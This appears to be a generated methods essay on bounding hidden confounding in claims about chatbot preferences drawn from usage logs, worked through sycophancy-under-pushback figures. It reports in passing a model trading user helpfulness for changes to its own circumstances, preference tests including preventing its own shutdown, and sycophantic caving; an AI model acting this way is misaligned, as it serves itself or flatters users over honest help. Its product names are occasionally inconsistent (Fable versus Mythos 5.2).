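# Sensitivity analysis and bounds for hidden confounding in claims about model preferences drawn from usage logs

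## What usage logs are taken to show about a model's preferences

Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding is a set of statistical methods for calculating how strong an unrecorded difference between two groups would have to be to overturn a conclusion drawn from comparing them. Statisticians developed many of these methods for medicine and public health, where researchers cannot randomly assign people to smoke or live near a factory. Companies that run chatbots store millions of conversations, which researchers use to infer what a model favours, avoids or gives way to. These records raise the same difficulty because users choose their own topics and wording. If a model behaves differently in two sets of conversations, the cause may be the feature the researchers are studying or some other difference between the users in each set.

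A usage log is a stored collection of real conversations between users and a deployed model, or the statistics computed from such a collection. A log-based preference claim is a statement, inferred from a usage log, that the model tends to favour or avoid something or to respond differently to it. In a blog post on the preferences that language models reveal through behaviour, the researcher Nottingham lists logs as one source of evidence, along with games and simulated environments, and realistic scenarios written for the purpose. Logs have the advantage of recording real situations, but they are hard to get because developers hold most of them. Outsiders mostly use public collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M.

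### How a conversation becomes a count

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a language model to read users' conversations, because having staff read a million of them would be slow and a serious breach of privacy. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, known as facets, and Claude answers each of them for every conversation in the sample. The system tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numeric questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. For open-ended questions, such as what task the user is working on, it groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The researcher receives only the tallies and descriptions,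 not the conversations themselves.

In spring 2026, three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, ran studies this way on roughly 250,000 conversations each. Each round of questions on the real data would have needed another privacy review, so the groups could not refine their questions over many rounds the way Anthropic's own teams do. Anthropic had them practise on a public dataset instead.

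An analyst who suspects that some trait of the users explains a result can normally go back to the records and code that trait. Here the records are closed, so the analyst can adjust only for traits that someone chose to code before the run, and only if the release includes the joint counts (how many conversations had both the trait and the behaviour). Published summaries often leave these counts out. The labels can also be wrong, which is a separate problem from confounding by user traits.

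Some of the behaviour in usage logs may also come from something other than the model being studied. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, runs behind safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and block some of them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. A researcher who took this fall for a change in Fable's willingness to help would be measuring the classifiers. When they block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers it, so the reply isn't Fable's either.

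### From a frequency to a "revealed" value

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a model's values from usage logs. They started with 700,000 claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the response depended more on interpretation than on fact. They then prompted Claude models to name the values in each conversation, defining an "AI value" as any normative consideration that seems to steer the response. For example, if a user complains of being in the wrong role at work, a response that suggests reshaping the role might be labeled "personal agency", while one that suggests using the time to build new skills might be labeled "professional growth". They found 3,307 distinct values, the most common being "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations.

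Huang and colleagues say they draw on revealed preference theory, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. In this theory, an observer can learn what consumers prefer from what they buy, without asking them, because the observer knows what else they could have bought and at what price. A chat log has no such clear list of alternatives and prices. The user's request sets the options, which differ from one conversation to the next.

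Take the finding about resistance. A labelling model sorted each response by how it treated the user's own values, from strong support to strong resistance. Strong resistance, meaning that Claude promoted opposing values or refused the request, made up 3.0% of conversations, or a little over 9,000. To see what went with it, the team compared the observed count O for each pair of labels with the count E to be expected if the two labels were unrelated, and computed the adjusted residual

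r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q)),

where p and q are the overall shares of the two labels. They treated residuals above 4.33 as significant, after a correction for the large number of comparisons. Users who expressed "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism" turned up disproportionately among the cases of strong resistance, and the paper accordingly reports that Claude resists values like moral nihilism.

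The residual does not support that last step. A large r shows that two labels coincide more often than chance would produce, but it does not measure the size of the difference, since r doubles when the proportions stay the same and the number of conversations quadruples. It also does not separate the user's stated outlook from the user's request. The paper reports that strong resistance tends to occur when people try to obtain harmful or explicit content, such as hacking techniques. The residual would be the same whether Claude responds to nihilism or declines to help with hacking and the people who want that help tend to talk like nihilists.

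The 3.0% depends on users' requests as well as on Claude. If twice as many users had asked for hacking help that week, the share would have risen with no change in the model. Huang and colleagues are fairly careful about this in general terms. They judge values from patterns in responses, make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties, and say that conversations alone cannot fully settle what the underlying values are.

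### The comparison behind the claim

We use two terms from causal inference to describe what a log would have to show. The exposure is the feature of a conversation whose effect on the model is in question, such as its topic or whether the user pushes back. The outcome is the model behaviour we count, such as a refusal or a sycophantic answer (one that flatters or agrees with the user more than is warranted). We write A = 1 when the exposure is present and Y = 1 when the outcome occurs.

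Now take a single conversation in which the user pushed back. The model responded in some way. Had the user not pushed back, in what was otherwise the same conversation, the model would have responded in some way too, perhaps identically. Statisticians call the two responses potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0). The log contains only one of them. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each potential outcome is really a probability of responding sycophantically. Nothing in the argument turns on this.)

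A claim such as "Claude gives in under pressure" is about Y(1) against Y(0) for the same conversations. One way to express it is the causal risk ratio:

Pr(Y(1) = 1) / Pr(Y(0) = 1).

The log supplies the observed risk ratio, which is the outcome's rate where the exposure occurred divided by its rate where it did not:

Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1) / Pr(Y = 1 | A = 0).

The two rates in the second formula come from different conversations with different people. Confounding is the difference between the formulas that arises when something affects both the exposure and the outcome. For example, a user who is already convinced that their partner is to blame may be more likely to argue with Claude, and may also tell the story so one-sidedly that Claude would have agreed without any pushback. If nobody coded that conviction, it is a hidden user factor, and it can make the effect of pushback look larger than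 it is.

This framework suits some exposures better than others. It is easy to imagine the same conversation without the user's objection, but much harder to imagine changing a conversation's topic from divorce to personal finance while keeping everything else the same, because almost everything else depends on the topic. Claims about topics are therefore vaguer than claims about pushback, even without confounding.

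### The guidance example

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) makes claims of both sorts and publishes enough figures for calculations. The team sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out the conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, about 6% of the total, and sorted them into nine domains. An automatic grader assessed Claude for sycophancy based on whether it was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly.

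| Guidance example | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Personal guidance conversations | 37,657 |
| Relationship conversations, as a share of these | 12% |
| Sycophancy, all guidance conversations | 9% |
| Sycophancy, relationship conversations | 25% |
| Sycophancy, spirituality conversations | 38% |
| Sycophancy when the user pushes back | 18% |
| Sycophancy when the user does not push back | 9% |
| Pushback in relationship conversations | 21% |
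| Pushback in other domains, on average | 15% |

The observed risk ratio for pushback is 18/9, or 2. The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the unrounded ratio could be from about 1.84 to 2.18.

The post does not give the overall share of conversations with pushback, but it can be calculated from the other figures. Relationship conversations contribute 0.12 × 21% and the rest contribute 0.88 × 15%, for a total of about 15.7%, or some 5,900 conversations. With this many conversations, sampling error is a minor concern. If the grader scored every conversation, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.9 to 2.1. That interval accounts only for sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if confounding produced the whole difference.

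If 15.7% of conversations had an 18% rate of sycophancy and the other 84.3% had a 9% rate, the overall rate should be about 10.4%, but the published rate is 9%. Rounding alone does not explain the difference. Even if every input was rounded in the direction that most reduces the gap, the overall rate would be about 9.9%, which does not round to 9%. The 15% pushback rate for other domains may be an unweighted average of eight domain rates, which would count small domains with a lot of pushback as much as large ones. For that to be the full explanation, pushback across all non-relationship conversations would have to be below about 10%, and the rounding would still have to reduce the gap. The grader may also have left some conversations out of one comparison and not the other. Because the post does not reconcile the numbers, calculations based on them can illustrate a method but cannot replace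 a re-analysis of the study.

Anthropic offers two reasons for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations: people push back more often there, and Claude is more likely to be sycophantic under pressure. The reported rates give this explanation little support. If Claude were sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it, whatever the topic, the expected rate would be 10.9% in relationship conversations and about 10.4% elsewhere, a difference of half a percentage point. The actual difference is far larger, since an overall rate of 9% would put the rate at about 6.8% outside relationship conversations, compared with 25% within them. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations than in others, most of the excess comes from something else associated with the topic.

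The pushback figure has its own problems, one of which comes from how sycophancy is graded. The grader checks, among other things, whether Claude holds its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that criterion only when a user pushes back. Some of the doubling may therefore arise because conversations with pushback offer more ways to count as sycophantic, even if pushback changes nothing else about how Claude responds.

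The comparison also treats pushback as the cause of sycophancy, but people often push back because of what the model has just told them. Anthropic reports that the Oxford group in the outside pilot found an association between Claude refusing or disagreeing and people pushing back, but the finding doesn't show which came first. If frank first answers provoke arguments and flattering ones do not, flattery would be overrepresented in conversations without pushback, and the log would understate the effect of pressure.

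All these figures describe models from spring 2026. Anthropic has released several successors since, so the 25% and the 18% should not be read as estimates for any model on sale in December 2026. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports that when users press the model on a claim that contradicts its knowledge, it gives in more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview but less often than the other recent Claude models. The guidance study also tested two newer models on logged conversations and found lower rates of sycophancy.

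### Disposition and preference

Even if pushback were shown to double the rate of sycophantic answers, this would establish only a disposition, which is how the model tends to behave under a stated condition. It would not establish that the model prefers to agree with people or wants their approval.

"Preference" in a richer sense usually means something like a stable ranking of options that holds up when the wording changes and explains what the model gives up to get what it ranks higher. Several different mechanisms could produce the same doubling without such a ranking. Anthropic thinks the cause is that it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, which makes neutrality harder when a user objects and Claude has heard only one side. Alternatively, Claude may treat an objection as evidence. People who push back often add facts, and some changes of mind that look like caving in are reasonable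 updates. A causal risk ratio of 2 is compatible with either mechanism and with a preference for approval.

Controlled experiments give more direct evidence of a model's preferences than usage logs do, because the researcher chooses which tasks the model sees. Anthropic offered Opus 5 pairs of realistic tasks in a 50-round tournament and used its choices to rank 3,640 tasks. In a second test, the company varied one feature of a task at a time, such as difficulty or harmfulness, and held the others constant. Hidden user factors can't distort such a comparison because it involves no users.

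Even so, a model's choices can be hard to interpret. In another experiment from the same system card, Opus 5 had to choose between a more helpful answer for a user and a change in its own circumstances, such as being consulted about its successor. It chose the change in 41% of trades, but in 68% of the responses where it did so, its reasoning mentioned that the change might also benefit users. Excluding the responses that mentioned this benefit lowered the rate to 26%. The same choice can therefore indicate different preferences depending on the reasons for it, and usage logs give an analyst less information for interpreting choices than this experiment did.

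### What published log studies do about confounding

No published log study of a model's dispositions appears to include a formal sensitivity analysis, which would calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to undo the result. *Values in the Wild* only tests its associations for statistical significance in the main text. The guidance post lists limitations, including unrepresentative users and grader error, and warns against causal conclusions about how much the new training data reduced sycophancy. It has no such warning for the pushback comparison, where the explanation about helpfulness and empathy directly follows the two rates.

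Some newer deployment figures come from A/B tests, a better design because companies ordinarily split traffic between versions at random. For Opus 5, Anthropic used such tests to measure the emotional tone of responses, which the system card calls affect, in about 40,000 claude.ai conversations per model. This measure describes how the text reads and doesn't show whether the model has feelings. Opus 5 had negative affect in 3.8% of conversations, and the next highest model, Opus 4.8, in 3.1%. If Anthropic split the traffic at random, the two models had similar users, and a hidden difference between users is unlikely to explain the gap.

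The random split protects only the comparison between models from confounding. The system card also reports that task failure accounted for 94.1% of the negative-affect conversations and abuse by users for 4.4%. Neither was randomly assigned, so any claim about what triggers negative affect in Opus 5 depends on comparing conversations that differ in many other ways.

The closest thing to a check on confounding is a study of users. In March 2026, as the trade publication PPC Land reported, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users. The gap persisted after the analysts controlled for task type, model, country and use case. This improves on a raw comparison, but the result concerns users' success, not the model's dispositions. The controls also cover only recorded factors. Long-standing users may differ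 from newcomers in patience or prior knowledge of the task, which the analysis did not control for.

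## How hidden facts about users can distort a comparison of conversations

In medicine, a hidden factor can affect a patient without leaving any trace in the records. A gene could make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, and act entirely inside the body. A language model has no such private connection to its user. It receives an input, which consists of the user's messages, any attached files and whatever text the company adds, and it produces a response. If two people send exactly the same input to the same model under the same settings, each possible answer is as likely for one as for the other. (Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, assume this for single exchanges, but not for longer conversations, where the user's later replies also shape the result.)

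Chance accounts for the remaining variation. In *RAW*, a study of how users react to refusals, Kireyev (2026) found two conversations that opened with identical requests to the chatbot Vicuna-13b, which refused in one and complied in the other.

A hidden user factor must therefore act through the input or through the choice of model and settings. Write U for the hidden factor and, as before, A for the exposure and Y for the outcome. Let R be the rest of the input, meaning everything the model reads apart from the exposure, and let S be the model version and its settings. The causal diagram for a log then has three paths, in which each arrow means "can affect":

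U → A → Y

U → R → Y

U → S → Y

No arrow runs straight from U to Y. In symbols,

Pr(Y = 1 | A, R, S, U) = Pr(Y = 1 | A, R, S).

A log-based preference claim is about the arrow from A to Y. The observed comparison also includes the other two paths, because conversations with the exposure tend to come from certain kinds of users, who also tend to write in certain ways or use certain settings. An analyst who could hold R and S fixed would not need to know anything about the users. Their age, mood or profession affects the comparison only by changing the model's input or which model receives it.

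This holds only for outcomes that the model produces. If the outcome is a user's rating, the direct arrow from U to Y returns. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people would. Their ratings would make jargon look more popular than it is.

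### Wording that nobody coded

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model prefers philosophy to spreadsheets and counts how often it answers each kind of request with enthusiasm. Suppose also that some users write warmly and others tersely, and that the model's enthusiasm depends on the tone of the message, not its topic.

| Toy case | Philosophy requests | Spreadsheet requests |
|---|---|---|
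| Share sent by warm users | 80% | 20% |
| Enthusiastic answers to warm users | 60% | 60% |
| Enthusiastic answers to terse users | 20% | 20% |
| Enthusiastic answers overall | 52% | 28% |

The overall rate for philosophy is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%, and for spreadsheets it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. The risk ratio is almost 1.9, although the model has no topic preference. Collecting ten times as many conversations would make the analyst more certain of the wrong conclusion. Coding the tone of each message would solve the problem, because the two topics have identical rates within each row.

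When the exposure has no effect and the hidden factor has two levels, the false gap is the product of two differences:

(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.24.

The first difference is how unevenly warm users are spread across the topics, and the second is how much users' warmth changes the model's behaviour. If either is zero, the gap disappears. If warm users sent 55% of philosophy requests and 45% of spreadsheet requests, the gap would shrink to 4 percentage points.

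Confounding can also hide a real preference. Suppose the users are the same, but the model is 24 points more enthusiastic about spreadsheets with everyone, so the spreadsheet rates become 84% for warm users and 44% for terse ones. The overall rate for spreadsheets is then 0.2 × 84% + 0.8 × 44% = 52%, the same as for philosophy, so the log shows no preference even though the model has a strong one.

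Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, found that answers posted on the question site Academia Stack Exchange on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. Questions and page views follow the same pattern, so the likely reason is that more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of the Monday answers and trained a model to favour higher-scoring answers. The training rewarded the phrase because of the day on which it appeared, and the word "Happy" appeared in 21.2% of the model's outputs, compared with 13.7% for a model that had only learned to imitate the answers.

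In existing chat logs the distortion can be large. Kireyev examines whether users are less likely to send another message when the model's first reply is a refusal. With Koala-13b, they were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. Adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request reduced the difference to 3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Refusals are more common for risky requests, and people who send those tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses. The same adjustment changed the estimate much less for older versions of GPT-4, so the size of the bias in one log is a poor guide to its size in another.

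Kireyev adjusted for a numerical summary of each opening message and a risk score, but noted that these might miss a feature of the user's style or signs of a jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals). A model could respond to either, and these users might behave differently from others however the model responds.

### How far context moves measured preferences

The toy case assumes that tone changes the rate of enthusiasm by 40 points. Real preference measurements may or may not be this sensitive to the surrounding text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are sensitive to the task in which a question comes up. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between pairs of options more than 1.2 million times in total. In one condition, the model saw only the question. In the others, it was writing a news article,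 a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to reason within that task before choosing.

In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, ranging from "better vibes" to higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the team tested every pair of contexts for a difference in choices. Of the 300 tests, 37% were significant. To check whether other changes would have the same effect, the team paraphrased the question or varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, for one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Paraphrasing produced significant differences in 10% of tests, and varying the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance. Changing the context produced them in 37% of tests for this model too.

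The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money or preventing the AI's own shutdown. The broad ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The team also calculated exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would give up for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure probably overstates the instability, since the extremes of five noisy estimates will differ even if the preference is constant. Between two contexts, the rate typically shifted by a factor of 1.55.

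All five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more than their averages across contexts when they were given only the question, and favoured the Global South more when they were writing a video blog. Conversations without a stated task are therefore not a neutral baseline. The team could not tell whether a context changes the model's ranking or only its guess about what the reader expects.

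Because the researchers assigned the contexts, no hidden user factor can explain these shifts. The experiment supports the arrow from R to Y, one of the two conditions for a false gap. The other condition, which depends on the log, is that context and exposure are associated, as they would be if students asked mostly about one country and video bloggers about another.

### Instructions and memory outside the log

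The rest of the input includes text that the user didn't type in the conversation and that the log may omit. A system prompt contains instructions that a company or app developer places before the conversation. Custom instructions are standing requests from the user, such as "be blunt with me", and a memory feature adds facts from earlier chats. If a log keeps only the visible messages, two requests can look identical even though the model received them with very different surrounding text.

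Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how much such text can affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a study chatbot in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The team then asked five models for personal advice, with and without each student's history, and a grading model judged whether the advice was too agreeable. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of the user, increased sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Even invented conversations raised sycophancy by 15% in Llama 4 Scout, so some of the increase was unrelated to the individual user.

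The models are older and the group of students is small, but the task is close to the guidance example. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude lists memory and past-chat search among the features that people can turn on and off. If people who use memory also push back on Claude more often, some of memory's effect will look like an effect of pushback in the log. The guidance post does not give separate sycophancy rates for people with and without memory.

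Companies also change system prompts without users noticing. InfoQ (2026) reported that on April 16, 2026, Anthropic instructed its programming tool Claude Code, through the system prompt, to keep final responses to 100 words or less. Further tests showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company withdrew the change on April 20. A log that spans those days mixes answers given under different instructions. This would bias a comparison only if the exposure was also more common on some days than on others. An analyst with timestamps can check for this bias and may find that it is small. In Kireyev's largest datasets, the refusal rate tripled during the collection period, but adjusting for the date moved the estimates by at most 0.13 points.

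### Which model answered

A user's choices can also determine S, the model and its settings. People who pay for a more capable model may ask it harder questions, so comparing hard and easy questions in a pooled log would partly mean comparing two models. The guidance post reports sycophancy rates for claude.ai conversations as a whole, not by model.

The software can also change the model in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Opus 5 answers the biology requests that Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers block. The classifiers check everything the model reads, and a file, a web search result or a stored memory can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's support pages. Two people who type the same message may therefore get answers from different models.

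Opus 5 has a similar fallback, which each user can turn off. With it off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message and try again, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The setting therefore affects both how the request is worded and which model answers it. Someone with the fallback on gets a weaker model's answer to the original request, while someone with it off may get Opus 5's answer to a reworded one.

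Public logs also have such gaps. The website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M let users adjust the temperature with a slider but did not record their choices. WildChat, another public collection, did record the temperature, and Kireyev found that at least 99.6% of its conversations with each model studied used the default value.

Technical faults can also affect some users and not others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that in August 2025 a bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with a different configuration. A later change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, and many users got worse answers while others saw nothing unusual. A random fault is equally likely to affect conversations with and without the exposure. A fault becomes a confounder only if it affects one group more than the other.

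### Reactions over several turns

A user's influence grows as the conversation goes on, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next answer. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist and an internet troll both get the uncivil one, which opens with the same message for both. The therapist calms the exchange, while the troll responds with insults and it escalates. Randomisation made the two groups comparable at the start, but it did not assign the amount of incivility each person then experienced.

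In a usage log, not even the start of a conversation is randomised. Kireyev found that a refusal in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue, though the margin of error was very wide. Of the messages with any text that followed a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. Many other messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produce what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points. An analyst who counted the conversations in which this model eventually complied would be measuring its users' persistence as well as how readily it gives in.

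### Pushback in the guidance example

Pushback is a reaction to an answer Claude has already given. The user makes a request, Claude answers, the user accepts the answer or objects, and Claude answers again. The claim that Claude gives in under pressure is about its answer after the objection, but the published rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without describe whole conversations, including what Claude wrote before anyone objected.

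Conversation length alone could produce such a gap. Suppose 80% of users stop after three answers and the other 20% continue to fifteen. Each answer has a 2% chance of being sycophantic, and each user message after the first independently has a 4% chance of containing pushback. A short conversation then has a 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6% chance of including a sycophantic answer and a 1 − 0.96² ≈ 8% chance of including pushback. For a long conversation, the chances are 1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26% and 1 − 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 44%. Long conversations therefore make up more than half of those with pushback but only 13% of those without. Across all conversations, 17.7% of those with pushback include a sycophantic answer, compared with 8.6% of those without.

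This almost exactly matches the published pattern, even though pushback has no effect on any answer in the example. The example shows that the two published rates cannot rule out conversation length as the explanation. It is not evidence that length is the real explanation, because the lengths and probabilities were invented to fit and the post does not report how long the conversations were.

It is better to compare only Claude's next answer in conversations that have all reached the same point, such as the second user message. Comparing conversations of equal final length would not be safe, because an objection can itself prolong a conversation.

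If users argue more with frank first answers, the bias runs in the opposite direction and can be large. Suppose 8% of first answers are sycophantic, and users object to 5% of those but to 17% of the frank ones. If nothing changed after the first answer, the sycophancy rate would be 2.5% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without it, so pushback would appear to reduce sycophancy. For the rate in conversations with pushback to reach 18%, Claude would have to give way in about 16% of the conversations where users objected to a frank answer.

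The grader's criterion about holding a position when challenged can't be applied without a challenge, so the potential outcome Y(0) is undefined for that part of the label. This problem is separate from confounding. An analyst could avoid it by grading the next answer on something that can happen with or without a challenge, such as whether Claude declares an absent partner to be in the wrong.

Pushback also combines several things in one message. Anthropic reports that some people criticise Claude's first assessment, while others supply large amounts of one-sided detail. That detail is part of the exposure if the claim is about pushback as it occurs in practice, but if the claim is only about objecting, the detail is uncoded wording that confounds the comparison.

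### Confounders, mediators and reverse causation

A confounder, such as the user's persistence in the length example, is not an effect of the exposure. A mediator carries some of the exposure's effect to the outcome. For instance, an objection may lead Claude to apologise, and the apology may make Claude more likely to concede the rest. In reverse causation, the outcome, or an early part of it, causes the exposure, as when a frank first answer provokes an argument.

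The same variable can be a confounder in one log and a mediator in another. In the toy case, warm people happen to ask about philosophy, so tone is a confounder. If the topic itself made everyone write more warmly, tone would be a mediator and the 24-point gap would be a real effect of topic, though still a poor reason to say that the model likes philosophy. The switch from Fable to Opus on biology requests is mostly a mediator. It is part of the topic's effect on what users of the product receive, but someone studying Fable alone would want to exclude it.

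Sensitivity analysis addresses only confounders. Mediators need no correction, and adjusting for one removes part of the effect under study. Fresh and Shin add that a feature one researcher treats as a mediator may be what another wants to study, so analysts have to specify which effect they mean.

To handle reverse causation, the analyst has to put the events in order before calculating anything. Claude's first answer is then an ordinary confounder that the analyst can code from the log. It affects both the user's objection and Claude's next answer, partly because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. If the whole conversation has a single label, a sycophantic first answer determines the outcome by itself. This is much stronger than the influence of any user trait, so an analyst who considers only user traits might wrongly dismiss a hidden factor of the required strength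 as implausible.

### Why matching on every word does not help

Since everything about the user acts through the input and the settings, it may seem enough to compare conversations with the same text. But the exposure is itself part of the text. Two conversations that agree in every word also agree on whether the user pushed back. A causal comparison needs what statisticians call positivity or overlap, meaning that among the conversations being compared, some have the exposure and some do not:

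0 < Pr(A = 1 | what the analyst holds fixed) < 1.

If the analyst holds the whole input fixed, this probability is always either 0 or 1.

The analyst therefore has to hold everything except the exposure fixed. For pushback, this means matching the conversation up to the objection. For a topic such as divorce, hardly any text would be left to match. Even for pushback, Fresh and Shin point out, so many histories are possible that each may be effectively unique in the data. The problem remains if the analyst codes a long list of features instead of using the full text. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, about 28 for every conversation in the guidance example.

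Kireyev's data show how scarce comparable cases can be. In one dataset, Vicuna-13b refused 537 of the 2,207 risky requests, but matching refused and answered requests with broadly similar wording and nearly equal risk scores produced only 61 pairs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose compressing the text into a smaller set of features and assuming that these capture everything that affects the outcome. This assumption is hard to check, and a summary coarse enough to make conversations comparable will usually omit some wording that the model responds to.

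## Worst-case bounds and the assumptions that narrow them

Even when an analyst cannot find comparable conversations to match, a usage log limits how large or small the effect of pushback could be. In what economists call partial identification, the data and the stated assumptions give a range that contains the true effect. Charles Manski worked out the basic range for causal effects in 1990. It requires no assumption about why some users push back and others don't, so no hidden user factor can make it wrong. It does require correct labels and a complete log, because missing conversations need bounds of their own.

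### Filling in the missing outcomes

Every logged conversation reveals one potential outcome and leaves the other blank. Let p be the share of conversations with pushback, r₁ the rate of sycophancy in those conversations, and r₀ the rate in the others. If every user had pushed back, the overall rate would have been

Pr(Y(1) = 1) = r₁p + m₁(1 − p),

where m₁ is the rate that the conversations without pushback would have had with it. If nobody had pushed back, the overall rate would have been

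Pr(Y(0) = 1) = r₀(1 − p) + m₀p,

where m₀ is the rate that the conversations with pushback would have had without it. The log supplies p, r₁ and r₀. About m₁ and m₀ we know only that they lie between 0 and 1.

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, fills these gaps with their extreme values. The average effect of pushback is the first rate minus the second. It is smallest when m₁ = 0 and m₀ = 1, and largest when m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0:

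lowest = r₁p − r₀(1 − p) − p

highest = r₁p − r₀(1 − p) + (1 − p).

The upper and lower bounds on the effect differ by (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever the data. Each conversation has one unobserved outcome, and changing it from 0 to 1 moves that conversation's effect by one. Without data, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the log halves the possible range.

It never removes zero. The lowest value can also be written as

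−[p(1 − r₁) + (1 − p)r₀],

which is minus the share of conversations that go against the claim, either because the user pushed back and Claude was not sycophantic or because Claude was sycophantic without any pushback. The highest value is the share of conversations that fit the claim. A share can't be negative, so the range always runs from zero or below to zero or above.

In the guidance example, p is about 0.157, r₁ is 0.18 and r₀ is 0.09. If everyone had pushed back, the rate of sycophancy could have been anywhere from 2.8% to 87.1%. If nobody had, it could have been anywhere from 7.6% to 23.3%. The effect therefore lies between 0.028 − 0.233 ≈ −0.20 and 0.871 − 0.076 ≈ +0.80. The observed risk ratio is 2, but the causal risk ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 11.5.

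The interval leans towards positive effects because 77% of the conversations had neither pushback nor sycophancy, and the upper end assumes that Claude would have given in to an objection in every one of them, so the lean isn't evidence of a positive effect. If the two published rates had been identical, at 9% each, the interval would still have leaned that way, running from −0.22 to 0.78. As we saw, the figures in the guidance post are slightly inconsistent, and a pushback share of 10% would move the interval to −0.16 to 0.84 without changing its width.

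Recording more about the users doesn't narrow the bounds by itself either. An analyst could split the log by age, topic and tone and calculate the bounds within each group, but each group's interval would still have width 1, and so would their average. These traits narrow the bounds only when combined with an assumption, such as that users in the same group are comparable.

Knowing the order of events is more useful. If the first answer is sycophantic, the whole conversation is labeled sycophantic whether or not the user then objects, so we also know the label it would have had if the user had acted differently. If the first answer was sycophantic in every sycophantic conversation without pushback, the lower bound would rise from −0.20 to about −0.13. The guidance post does not report when the sycophancy occurred, but a classifier could record it.

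### If pushback never lowers sycophancy

To narrow the range further, the analyst has to assume something about the blanks. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, restate two assumptions that they had combined in a paper of 2000. The first, monotone treatment response, concerns how the outcome in a single case reacts to the exposure. Here it means that there is no conversation in which pushback would make Claude less sycophantic:

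Y(1) ≥ Y(0) in every conversation.

The lower end then rises from −0.20 to 0, and the upper end stays at 0.80. The analyst has ruled out negative effects by assumption, without evidence from the log, and the bounds still allow for no effect.

The assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Some users object that Claude is being too nice and ask for a franker opinion. Others defend themselves with details that count against them. Anthropic describes a person who asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed to anxious thoughts the person had described during the conversation. A user who adds detail to win an argument may give the model similar evidence.

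A few such cases don't ruin the result. If pushback would prevent sycophancy in at most 3% of conversations, the lower end is −0.03 instead of 0, and in general the end drops by whatever share the analyst allows. (Weakening the assumption to "pushback does not lower sycophancy on average" would be pointless, since that is the conclusion we want to test.)

The published label also makes the assumption look safer than it is. The grader's criterion about holding a position applies only after a challenge, so pushback can hardly reduce sycophancy on that criterion. This reflects how sycophancy is graded rather than how Claude treats people who argue with it.

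### If those conversations were more sycophantic anyway

The second assumption, monotone treatment selection, concerns which conversations attract pushback. It holds that conversations with pushback would have been at least as sycophantic on average as the others if everyone had pushed back, and also if nobody had. In our notation,

m₁ ≤ r₁ and m₀ ≥ r₀.

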